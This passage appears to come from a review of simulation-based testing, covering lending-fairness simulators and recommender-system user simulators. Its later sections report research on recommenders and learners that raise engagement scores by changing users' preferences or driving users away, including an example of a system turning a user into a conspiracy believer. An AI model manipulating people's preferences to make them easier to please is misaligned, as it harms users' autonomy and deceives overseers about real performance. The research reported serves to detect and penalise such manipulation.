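Some of these lessons from driving apply to any decision system. Similarity to past human decisions was a poor guide to driving performance, and estimating each path's outcome worked better. A lender should likewise measure success by repayment rather than by agreement with its loan officers. It should also include a trivial rule in every comparison, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did with their constant-speed car. If a simulator and a system share assumptions, as IDM traffic and IDM planners do, their agreement is weak evidence that the system works. Semi-synthetic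 credit data has the same weakness.

The close agreement between short tests and closed-loop scores is less likely to carry over to decisions such as lending. A 15-second driving simulation can include both the car's motion, which follows physical laws, and the reactions of nearby drivers, which come within seconds. No such laws determine what a refused applicant does next, and a loan may take years to go wrong. A driving planner can also detect that the car has drifted and correct its course several times a second, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

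Most of the gap driving researchers measured also seems to come from the car's own errors rather than other people's reactions. Reactive traffic barely changed how well NAVSIM agreed with nuPlan, and only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle. In lending, people's reactions are a large part of what a static test misses, so a lender could learn little about how well its own test predicts results after launch, even from a perfect correlation between two driving tests.

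## What do simulations of lending and other institutions show?

Researchers who simulate a lender instead of a car have to write their own rule for how people respond to a loan or a refusal.

Most of these simulators share one design. Each person in an artificial population has features the lender can see, such as a credit score, and hidden traits, such as the chance of repaying. The lender's policy approves or refuses each applicant, and the program randomly draws an outcome based on the hidden chance of repaying. An update rule then changes the person's score, wealth or likelihood of applying again, and the cycle repeats with the changed population. Because the researchers set the hidden traits, they can work out what would have happened to the applicants the lender refused.

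### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

Two common fairness rules for lending are demographic parity, under which the lender approves the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, under which it approves the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues asked whether these rules benefit a disadvantaged group once loans have changed people's credit scores.

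In their model, a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment raises the score by c₊ and default changes it by c₋, which is negative, so a loan changes the score on average by

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

If π(x) is the share of a group with score x and τ(x) is the chance that the bank approves them, the group's mean score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The scores of refused applicants stay the same.

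Suppose repayment raises a borrower's score by 10 points and default lowers it by 20, while the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. A borrower's score then rises on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%, but the bank profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. The table describes two groups of applicants.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Average change in score | Bank's average profit per loan |
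|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70% | +7 | +0.50 |
| 75% | 20% | 30% | +2.5 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | −8 | −2.00 |

A bank that seeks only profit lends to the people in the top row, and group A's mean score rises by 1.4 points. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. If group A makes up 10% of applicants, the profits from group B outweigh the losses from group A, so the bank approves 70% of each. Half of the people in group A's bottom row then get loans that most of them can't repay, and the group's mean score falls by 0.5 points. Under equal opportunity, the bank approves 62.5% of group A, and the group's mean score rises by 0.1 points, which is less than with no rule.

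The result depends on group A's size. If group A made up a third of applicants, its losses would cost the bank more, and the best common approval rate would be 40%. Group A's mean score would then rise by 1.9 points, the largest rise possible at any approval rate.

Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise a group's mean score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that neither is always better. They also prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's mean score if every loan that is profitable on average also helps the borrower on average. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and fairness rules do harm in fewer cases.

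The paper suggests that a bank could instead choose loans by their expected effect on scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of group A at a cost of 0.05 per member. But it would need to know Δ(x), the expected change in a borrower's score from a loan. The paper's experiments use 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, but they use assumed values for Δ(x) instead of measuring it.

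### From one decision to a hundred

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending, partly because over longer periods economic changes might matter more than the bank's choices. A team at Google that included D'Amour built ml-fairness-gym, a set of simulators for studying many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a 100-step run of the lending problem in which borrowers can reapply with their new scores.

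As in the one-step model, a lender that followed equal opportunity lent more to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender did, and the gap in credit scores widened. But that group also received many more loans over the whole run. Srinivasan points out that the group could be called better or worse off, depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to loans.

The longer run also showed that a lender can satisfy the equal opportunity rule every year and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in the first year and 90% in the second, with the same rates for both groups. If one group has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the lender approves 80% of them over the two years. If the other group has 300 and then 100, the lender approves only 60%.

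*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists three other environments in ml-fairness-gym. In attention allocation, an agent decides which sites to monitor for incidents. A one-step analysis can treat each site's incident rate as given, but over many steps the agent's choices also affect what it learns, because it is less likely to discover incidents at sites it neglects. In college admissions, students can change their features at different costs, for instance by taking preparation courses. If two students each score five points below the cutoff and only one can afford a course, they would look equal on last year's scores, but the simulated college would admit the one who can afford it. The third environment simulates vaccine allocation.

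### Real starting points and invented changes

WhyNot is a collection of simulators for testing methods of causal inference, which estimate the effect of an action from data. It includes the lending model of Liu and colleagues and the credit model of Perdomo and colleagues, as well as simulators of HIV treatment, the American opioid epidemic, and predators and prey. According to WhyNot's *Simulators* page, they "are not intended to be realistic models of the world". They are meant to reproduce the technical difficulties of estimating effects in the real world, and critics have disputed the realism of many of them.

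Such a simulator can still be a good test of an estimation method. Researchers need to know the true effect to check an estimate, and in a simulator the program sets that effect. But a bank choosing between lending policies needs the effects to have realistic sizes, because a different size could change which policy is best.

*IncomeSCM* (Johansson, 2024) adds realism by fitting part of a simulator to Adult, a dataset of 30,162 people's records from the 1994 US census database. Johansson drew a diagram of which variables cause which, in which education affects the type of employer, the type of employer affects occupation, and all three affect income. For most variables, a statistical model fitted to the data predicts the variable from its causes. Together these models generate an artificial starting population with realistic combinations of age, education and income.

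The census data contain one record per person, so they can't show how anyone changes from year to year. Johansson therefore wrote the rules for those changes by hand, though many of them reuse models fitted to the data. For example, age rises by one each year, and relationship status stays the same with a fixed probability and is otherwise redrawn from the fitted model. Johansson also added a variable for whether someone studies that year, to test estimates of how studying affects later income.

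Johansson argues that changes are usually simpler than starting points, since next year's income tends to be close to this year's. That is plausible, but the effect of studying on later income depends partly on hand-designed rules, because the census data don't record who was studying. Several estimation methods fitted the simulated records about equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they estimated effects. Likewise, a simulator could closely reproduce a bank's old records but mispredict the effects of a new policy.

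Recent tests of fair lending methods have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) starts from real credit scores, criminal justice records and Brazilian school exam results, but assumes simple rules for how people change. In its simulations, however, one method is given the true disparity between groups, including among refused applicants. This provides a standard, unavailable to any real lender, for judging methods that have to work with selective labels.

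### Which settings drive unfairness?

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about a simulator by running it under many settings. Its lending study has 768 combinations of settings: two policies (maximum profit or equal opportunity), eight weights the bank can give to a default, four increases in score after repayment (8 to 20 points), four decreases after default (16 to 40 points), and three versions of how scores shift.

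She and her colleagues repeated each combination until its average was stable, which took 6,844 runs in all. For each run, they recorded the largest increase in the gap between Black and White applicants' approval rates. They fitted a regression to estimate how much of the variation in this measure came from each setting and each pair of settings. They did the same for two other systems, with measures of unfairness suited to each. The table shows the most influential setting in each study.

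| System | Most influential setting | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The bank's policy | 77% |
| Scores for the risk of opioid addiction | The type of prediction model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | The share of incidents police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

In the lending study, the profit-maximising policy led to less unfairness than equal opportunity. How far scores fell after a default accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. In the policing study, police found more incidents in the hotspots they patrolled, which led the model to predict more crime there. The average measure of unfairness rose from 0.7% to 21.5%, but it rose less if police also found many incidents elsewhere.

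Results like these can show developers which uncertainties are worth investigating. A bank that trusted the lending study would not need to measure precisely how a default affects credit scores before choosing a policy. She and colleagues also sped up the method by running only 33 of the 768 combinations, chosen so that every pair of values appeared at least once. This took six minutes instead of 2.3 hours and produced a similar ranking of the important settings.

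But the shares depend on the ranges the researchers chose. If they had compared two nearly identical policies, the choice of policy would have explained very little. All 768 combinations also have the same basic structure, and no setting covers people who stop applying after a refusal.

She and colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes. They note that their lending result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, but the agreement is weak support because they took their lending model from that paper and from ml-fairness-gym and used the same credit data.

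### Eutopia's 24,000 borrowers

Eutopia, the lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia*, makes the number of applications depend on the lender's earlier decisions. Its population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women drawn from the Adult data. These data do not record wealth, so Eutopia's developers predicted each person's chance of earning over $50,000 and converted it into a starting wealth of $10,000 to $200,000. On average, the men start with $13,200 more than the women.

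Each person has a fixed loan size, typically around $30,000, and a fixed risk of default. A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan:

new wealth = old wealth + 0.17 × loan, if the borrower repays

An applicant's wealth stays the same if they default or the lender refuses the loan. The lender earns 18% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it makes a profit on average only when it lends to people whose default risk is below about 15%. Within each group, default risk runs from 25% for the poorest person to 5% for the richest, so men and women have the same average risk.

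The rate at which group g applies for loans at time t is

λ_g = f(μ_g) + 0.3 Σ e^(−2(t − t_j))

where μ_g is the group's average wealth and the sum runs over the times t_j of its past approvals. Each approval therefore leads to more applications from the same group for a short time. The base rate f also rises with the group's wealth relative to the average. If men averaged $110,000 and women $90,000, the base rate for men would be 1.5 times that for women. A lender that approved everyone would then give men more loans, which would make them richer still and widen the difference in applications.

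The developers compared two ways of learning a lending policy by trial and error. The ordinary learner treats the population's behaviour as fixed. The performative learner accounts for how its policy changes the population, in order to find a performatively optimal policy. Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps and then ran for another 3,000 episodes, during which it kept learning and wealth carried over. The developers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

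Besides profit, the lender could pursue one of six fairness goals. For either the groups' average wealth or their approval rates among creditworthy applicants, it could try to narrow the gap between the two groups, raise the lower figure, or raise the sum. The table shows the final results, with standard deviations across seeds. Profit is in millions of units and the wealth gap is in units, where one unit is $1,000.

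| Goal besides profit | Profit, ordinary | Profit, performative | Wealth gap, ordinary | Wealth gap, performative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth: narrow the gap | 0.37 ± 0.39 | 4.91 ± 0.58 | 745 ± 1,288 | 46.5 ± 82.1 |
| Wealth: raise the lower | 1.10 ± 0.10 | 1.27 ± 0.06 | 3,190 ± 69 | 3,082 ± 27 |
| Wealth: raise the sum | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 4.72 ± 1.35 | 3,170 ± 83 | 1,956 ± 1,013 |
| Approval: narrow the gap | 1.13 ± 0.06 | 7.44 ± 0.41 | 3,155 ± 104 | 1,087 ± 332 |
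| Approval: raise the lower | 1.11 ± 0.10 | 6.71 ± 1.23 | 3,177 ± 55 | 208 ± 1,329 |
| Approval: raise the sum | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 6.76 ± 1.14 | 3,116 ± 136 | 535 ± 1,187 |
| None | 1.09 ± 0.10 | 7.50 ± 0.19 | 3,138 ± 125 | 1,181 ± 110 |

The performative learner that optimized for a narrower wealth gap ended with a gap of 46.5 and a profit of 4.91 million, about two-thirds of the 7.50 million it earned when it optimized for profit alone. *Simulating Eutopia* concludes that lenders should account for how people respond and should measure fairness by people's later wealth rather than by approval rates.

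The results for approval rates show why the two kinds of goal can conflict. The performative learner with the goal of narrowing the gap in approval rates approved 65% of applications from each group, so an audit of those rates would have found almost no difference between men and women. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women only 1.5 million, and over the whole run men received four times as many loans per person. More than a fifth of each group never received a loan.

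### How firm are Eutopia's conclusions?

Under the best policy, the wealth gap grew to 46.5, more than three times the starting gap of 13.2. A lender that refused everyone would have kept the gap at its starting level. But under the best policy each group's average wealth also grew by roughly 750, so the two groups gained almost equally.

Some standard deviations are larger than the averages, including 82.1 for the gap of 46.5 and 1,329 for the gap of 208. These gaps compare the groups' average wealth across all ten seeds, so a run that ends with men ahead can cancel out one that ends with women ahead. For one version of the performative learner, the gap calculated this way was 72, while the average size of the gap in individual runs was 252.

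The result of 46.5 in the first row of the table comes from a variant with a fixed fairness weight of 1.87. In the other rows with a fairness goal, the program raises the weight while the lender misses its target and lowers it once the lender meets the target. With an adjustable weight, the first row's gap would be 71.9 ± 298 and its profit 1.30 million, which is 17% of the profit-only figure, compared with 65% for the fixed weight. The adjustable-weight result belongs in the first row if all rows are to use the same method.

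When the goal was to raise the poorer group's wealth, both learners left a gap of more than 3,000 between men and women. Men ended far ahead under the ordinary learner. The performative learner, which takes account of how people respond, favoured women at first and later approved everyone. By then the women were richer and applied more often, so their lead kept growing.

The ordinary learner is also a weak baseline. In six of the seven rows, its results are almost the same as if it had approved everyone, a rule that earned 1.13 million and left a gap of 3,263. The developers also tried soft actor-critic, another learner that ignores the population's response. Given the goal of narrowing the wealth gap, it ended with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million, both better than the performative learner's results. The developers left it out of the main comparison because it learned much the same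 cutoff for most of the goals, which makes it poorly suited to comparing them. Its result still shows that a lender in Eutopia can narrow the gap without a performative learner.

The performative learner predicts how its policy will change the population by running a simplified copy of Eutopia's own rules for wealth and applications, an advantage a real lender would lack. The method and the test therefore share assumptions, as in some of the experiments on semi-synthetic credit data. A fairer test would give the learner a wrong or incomplete version of the rules and measure how much worse its results were.

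The developers varied the strength of the response, using the version with an adjustable weight. When approvals had half their usual effect on wealth and applications, the average gap in individual runs fell from 252 to 96. When they had twice the usual effect, the gap rose to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. Both halving and doubling the initial wealth gap increased the final gap, but results varied too much between seeds to establish by how much.

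They did not vary the form of the response. In Eutopia, a refusal has no direct effect on whether people apply again. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, instead simulates applicants who drop out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. Both assumptions are plausible, and a policy that does well under one might do badly under the other.

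### When two simulators disagree

In FairSense, the profit-maximising lender was the fairest. In Eutopia, the profit-maximising lender left a wealth gap of 1,181, slightly more than the 1,087 left by a lender that tried to equalise approval rates. The results differ partly because FairSense mainly measures the difference in approval rates, while Eutopia mainly measures the difference in wealth.

The simulators also differ in what a default does to the borrower. In FairSense, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so lending too freely can harm a group. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults loses nothing, so no loan can make anyone poorer, and a bank can't use the simulator to study the risk of pushing borrowers into debt. *Simulating Eutopia* describes its results for approval rates as a reproduction of the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues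 found. But the harm in their model came from loans that people couldn't repay, while the gap in Eutopia comes from one group applying more often.

### The argument over stylised simulators

The main reason to use simulations is that nobody can try every policy on real people. To measure the long-term harm of a lending rule in practice, a researcher would have to use a rule they expect to do harm, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending laws. One research team adds that fully validating its results would require running a real system under every combination of settings, and it knows of no such data for the systems it studied. Simulations can also cover long periods with little computing. For example, one 4,000-episode run of Eutopia takes about an hour on two processor cores.

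The obvious objection is that the results depend on what researchers assume. The simulated gap will grow through applications if they assume that approvals lead to more applications, and through defaults if they assume that defaults damage credit scores. Starting from real records, as with semi-synthetic credit data, doesn't remove the problem.

She and colleagues reply that a model of the world doesn't have to be accurate, because the purpose is to vary the assumptions and find out which ones matter. This is a good answer when the numbers are uncertain, such as how many points a borrower loses after a default. It is less convincing when the mechanism is uncertain, since varying the size of that loss can't show what happens if refused applicants stop applying. Researchers would need to include several kinds of response in the same study and report which conclusions hold under all of them.

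How much realism a simulation needs also depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues tested the belief that fairness rules help disadvantaged groups, and one plausible model in which the rules cause harm is enough to show that they don't always help. Recommending a policy requires much more realism. *Simulating Eutopia* recommends that lenders aim to narrow the wealth gap, but the evidence better supports the paper's caveat that the simulator offers no universal recipe for long-term fairness.

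Lenders could replace some of the assumptions with measurements. She and colleagues suggest comparing a simulator's predictions with data collected after launch and correcting the model when they differ. Loans approved at random, like Monedo's, could also show how an approval affects a borrower's own later applications. They would provide less evidence on whether approvals encourage other people in the same group to apply, the response assumed in Eutopia.

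## How are recommender systems tested on users whose tastes change?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that people see, can change what people want, so they have no fixed measure of success. A lender, by contrast, earns the same profit from a repaid loan whatever the borrower thinks of it. Testing a recommender system requires a model of how tastes respond to recommendations. Testers must also decide whether to judge the system by the tastes its users had before, the tastes it gave them, or the tastes they would have had without it.

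### Why old clicks favour the old system

A recommender shows each user a short list, the user picks something or leaves, and the developers retrain the system on a log that includes those choices. The log is another case of selective labels, because users can click only on the items they are shown.

Suppose 90% of a video site's recommendations are history films and 10% are gardening films. Users click on 10% of the history films and 20% of the gardening films. After 1,000 recommendations, the log contains 90 clicks on history and 20 on gardening. A common test is to hide some of these clicks and measure how many each new system predicts. A system that always recommends history predicts 82% of them, and one that always recommends gardening predicts 18%, although users are twice as likely to click on a gardening film when they see one. If the site then adopts the history system, its next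 log will contain no gardening clicks.

Off-policy evaluation can correct this error for a single visit, but it can show how a month of gardening films changes people's tastes only if the log includes users who were shown such films for a month. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *RECSIM* that this is unlikely, because a system built to get the next click rarely takes the series of actions that a system with longer-term aims would choose.

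### RecSim and its successors

Ie and colleagues at Google Research released RecSim, a toolkit for building artificial users. A user model gives each user visible features, such as age, and hidden ones, such as interests. A document model creates the items, and a choice model determines which item on a list the user picks. A transition model then changes the user's interests, satisfaction or remaining time.

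In one RecSim environment, each user has an interest I between −1 and 1 in every category. According to *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020), after the user consumes an item, interest in its category rises with probability (1 + I)/2 and falls with probability (1 − I)/2, in steps that shrink near either end of the scale. An interest of 0.6 therefore has an 80% chance of rising, while an interest of −0.6 has a 20% chance. Because likes and dislikes both tend to grow stronger, a recommender tested on these users will appear to make tastes more extreme, whether or not it would do so to real people.

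Ie and colleagues advise against using RecSim's environments as benchmarks, except to study the specific effects built into them. RecSim also assumes that a system's dealings with one user never affect another. Two later simulators, *T-RECS* (2021) and the one that Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, describe, include the people who create content as well as those who consume it. T-RECS by default predicts how much a user will like an item with the sum

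u · x = Σ u_k x_k

where u_k is the user's taste for attribute k and x_k is how much of that attribute the item has. RecSim NG can also learn parts of its user models from data, including hidden states such as frustration.

### RecLoop's 24,000 shoppers

Many newer simulators use a language model to simulate the user. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey of recommenders that involve AI agents, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) found that the share of papers using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

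*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on such users to study whether repeated retraining narrows what people see. Its simulator, RecLoop, compares four recommenders. SASRec and Mamba4Rec score every product and recommend the highest-scoring ones. TIGER and OneRec are generative recommenders, which represent each product as a sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produce a recommendation one code at a time.

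The simulated users are based on Amazon customers, 4,905 who reviewed office products and 19,412 who reviewed toys and games. A language model turned each customer's purchases and reviews into a first-person profile of interests, habits and motives. Each run then went through 15 cycles of three steps:

1. The recommender shows every user five products.
2. The language model Qwen3-8B reads the user's profile, the user's choices from the last five cycles and the new list, then picks exactly one product and gives a reason.
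3. The program adds the choice to the user's history and retrains the recommender on all the histories.

Every fifth cycle, the language model also reviews everything the user has chosen in the simulation and updates the profile, keeping the original as a fixed reference.

Yang and colleagues measured narrowing in four ways. Category entropy measures the variety of categories in one user's list. If p_c is the share of the list in category c, the entropy is −Σ p_c log p_c, which is 0 for five products from one category, 0.50 for a split of four and one, and 1.61 for five different categories. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two users' lists by dividing the number of products on both lists by the number on either. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that at least one user sees. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the system distributes its recommendations among products,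 from 0 if all products appear equally often to nearly 1 if a handful of products account for almost all recommendations.

| System | Overlap at the end, office products | Overlap at the end, toys | Gini for toys, first and last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

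For office products, the generative recommenders kept users' lists more different from one another. By the end, two SASRec users had nearly two of their five products in common on average, compared with fewer than one for two OneRec users. All four systems still concentrated their recommendations on very few products, with final Gini coefficients between 0.966 for OneRec and 0.993 for SASRec. A system would have OneRec's coefficient if it divided its recommendations equally among about 80 of the 2,420 products, and SASRec's if it divided them among about 17.

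For toys, the systems' ranking depends on the measure. TIGER had the least overlap between users but the highest Gini coefficient, and OneRec had the most overlap. Mamba4Rec, one of the traditional systems, spread its recommendations most evenly. Category entropy fell for every system on both datasets, except for OneRec on toys at the finest category level, where it stayed about 50% above its starting value. Yang and colleagues reported entropy relative to each system's own first cycle, so a system that starts with narrow lists can look more diverse than it is.

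They conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing, but their evidence is fairly consistent only for office products and is mixed for toys.

The codes also showed that the generative systems' recommendations narrowed. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. The entropy of the first code fell by 53.6% and that of the last code by only 13.4%, so TIGER still varied the details within a few broad groups of products. Larger models kept more variety. After the 15 cycles on toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 finest codes, while a version with half a billion used 70.

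Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the simulated users against real behaviour on these datasets, so small differences between systems may mean little. The simulated users also can't skip a list or leave the site. If all five products are unappealing, the user still picks one, and the recommender learns from that choice as if the user had wanted the product. Real customers can correct a recommender by ignoring it, so RecLoop may exaggerate how fast lists narrow.

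Narrowing is not always harmful. Someone shopping for a train set may be happy being shown five train sets, and none of the four measures takes into account what the user wants.

### Users who get tired

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, built a simulated user that can skip items and whose state changes after each one. The state consists of three numbers between 0 and 1: mental reserve C, emotional satisfaction E, and S, which measures how well the content fits the user's self-image. After each item they change as follows:

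C ← C + 0.35 (A − F)

E ← E + 0.35 (E* − E)

S ← S + 0.35 (S* − S)

A is the item's attraction, which depends partly on its novelty. F is the fatigue it causes, which depends on how demanding it is and how much it resembles what the user has already seen. E* and S* are the levels the item pulls the user towards. If a user with a satisfaction of 0.8 watches a series of dull videos, each with an E* of 0.2, satisfaction falls to 0.59 after the first video and 0.45 after the second.

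To make these users behave like real ones, Zhang and colleagues run recorded clicks through the same equations to estimate each person's state. They then train a small model to make similar choices in similar states, and use a language model when the small model has low confidence.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the gap between simulated and real click rates was 0.89 for a language model given only a prompt describing the user, and 0.26 for the full PsyBer-Agent. Removing the state equations raised the gap to 0.75, while removing the memory raised it only to 0.30. The error in the three numbers representing the user's state also fell, from 0.165 to 0.064. But the "correct" states came from the simulator's equations, so this result shows only that the simulator is consistent with its own assumptions, as they acknowledge.

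The size of the improvement depends on the test. In a comparison with other simulators on film data, PsyBer-Agent's click gap was 0.41, and it chose the film the real person had chosen 27.5% of the time, against 25.4% for the best competitor. Each user made only ten decisions in that test, which is too few to show whether fatigue and tastes would develop realistically over months. Zhang and colleagues also say their results don't establish that PsyBer-Agent can predict which of several recommenders would do best with live users.

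### One user, three winners

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would still have to decide how to score a system that changes its users. In a simple example, three recommenders each show mostly one kind of film: history, gossip or gardening. A user who rates each kind out of 10 starts by giving history 6, gossip 3 and gardening 4. Without any recommender, the user would take up gardening within a year and then give history 4, gossip 3 and gardening 7. Each recommender makes the user fonder of the films it shows, and the gossip recommender has the strongest effect. The table shows how the user would rate each recommender's films.

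| Recommender | By tastes at the start | By tastes after a year with it | By tastes after a year without any recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Gossip | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Gardening | 4 | 8 | 7 |

History wins by the user's earlier tastes, gossip by the later ones, and gardening by the uninfluenced ones.

The middle column shows each recommender's score on the data it produces. This was the right way to compare loan sizes, but here the gossip recommender has changed the tastes of the user who gives the ratings. Most engagement scores are like those in the middle column, because they count clicks and viewing time as they happen.

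### Tests for systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender can raise its score without getting better at its task. Suppose it predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half of its users and 50% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the less predictable half leaves, its accuracy rises to 90%. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents two small tests to find out which learning methods raise their scores in ways like this.

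In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always adds half a point to its score in the present round but takes a full point off the next, so a learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates averages 0. The learner is trained to maximize only its score in the present round, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test because it has learned to improve its own future conditions. A recommender with the same fault might show someone a less suitable article today because doing so will make that person easier to predict tomorrow.

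In the other test, the system predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both, but predicting above 0.5 for one makes the other less variable in the next round and so easier to predict.

Ordinary learners passed both tests, but many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had happened to cooperate had better conditions by the time they were compared, so they were more likely to be copied, even though no learner was planning ahead. A company that tries many versions of a recommender and keeps those with the most engagement after a month could select for manipulation in the same way.

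Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, was also set to ignore the future. It failed the cooperation test in three of five runs even without selection, so selection was not the only cause of failure.

Krueger and colleagues then tried "context swapping", which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from conditions they created themselves. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, though learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent.

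Context swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendations, in which users became more interested in a topic after seeing an article on it and visited less often if they disliked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some kinds of user away sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one kind of user was left. Krueger and colleagues built users' reactions to articles into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can amplify shifts in taste but not how large such shifts are in reality.

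### Estimating the shift before launch

An induced preference shift is a change in users' tastes caused by a particular recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that developers estimate this shift before they deploy a system. They train a model on past lists and choices to infer how each user's tastes are changing. To test a new recommender, they have it produce a list, simulate the user's choice with the model, add both to the user's history, and repeat. The method assumes a known rule for how tastes lead to choices, in which a user is more likely to pick items with a higher u · x, the dot product of the user's taste vector u and the item's feature vector x.

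Carroll and colleagues then score the chosen items by the tastes the recommender induced, the tastes users had at the start, and their "natural" tastes. They approximate natural tastes by the tastes users would develop if recommendations were random. The next table gives total scores for four recommenders in their simulation. Two maximise immediate or long-term engagement. The other two have a penalty for shifting tastes, which in practice means they maximise the sum of all three scores.

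| Recommender | By induced tastes | By starting tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement ranked first when judged by the tastes it induced, but last by users' starting tastes and by their natural tastes. It had moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable, which the researchers had deliberately made possible. Adding the penalty made it the best by both starting and natural tastes, but reduced its engagement by 30%. The penalised recommender also came first in the last column, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

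These scores use the simulated users' true tastes, which a real company could not observe. When Carroll and colleagues estimated tastes from the users' choices, the unpenalised long-term recommender's score by natural tastes rose from −1.09 to 2.05. The estimate made a manipulative system look acceptable, although the penalised version still had the higher sum. Estimates for real people could be worse, particularly if all the past data came from similar recommenders.

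Random recommendations are also an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, because they too can change tastes, for instance by introducing someone to a hobby they would never have looked for. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from natural or starting tastes only as a reason to investigate a system, because the change may be harmless or even good.

### Eight yardsticks and their flaws

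Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine more generally how to judge a system when a person's preferences change. They extend the usual mathematical model of an agent taking a series of actions so that the person's way of scoring those actions can change, and compare eight ways to define the best policy.

| What the score uses | Main weakness |
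|---|---|
| Tastes at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final tastes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Starting tastes | Can trap people in their old tastes |
| Natural tastes | Can't credit a system for improving on them |
| Tastes at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often allows only doing nothing |
| The immediate reaction alone | Can favour clickbait |
| One set of tastes judged to be correct | Someone has to choose it |
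| All tastes the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The main example is Bob, who would hate to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of 100 over three steps. A system judged by his tastes at each moment will therefore turn him into a believer. Judging it by his starting tastes prevents this, but if Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep him one. If he later changed his mind on his own, the system would try to make him a believer again.

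Serving a user's starting tastes doesn't rule out influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his starting tastes will push him into poetry and keep him there. Serving his natural tastes, as the 2022 proposal suggests, leads to the same outcome, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

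Carroll and colleagues also respond to a proposal, which they attribute to Krueger and colleagues among others, to keep systems short-sighted so that they gain nothing by changing people. A system that looks only one step ahead may still choose clickbait, which wins the next click but reduces the user's trust. Looking further ahead would reveal that harm, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from changing people. For a simple class of cases in which tastes can change once and never change back, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system judged at each moment by people's tastes at that moment will always influence them if it looks far enough ahead and their new tastes allow a higher average score.

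The last yardstick in the table is the most cautious, and all three possible recommenders for the user in the example fail it. Suppose that without a recommender the user watches equal amounts of history, gossip and gardening. This mix scores an average of 4.3 by the user's starting tastes and 4.7 by the uninfluenced later tastes. The history recommender fails because it scores only 4 by the later tastes. The gossip and gardening recommenders fail because they score 3 and 4 by the starting tastes.

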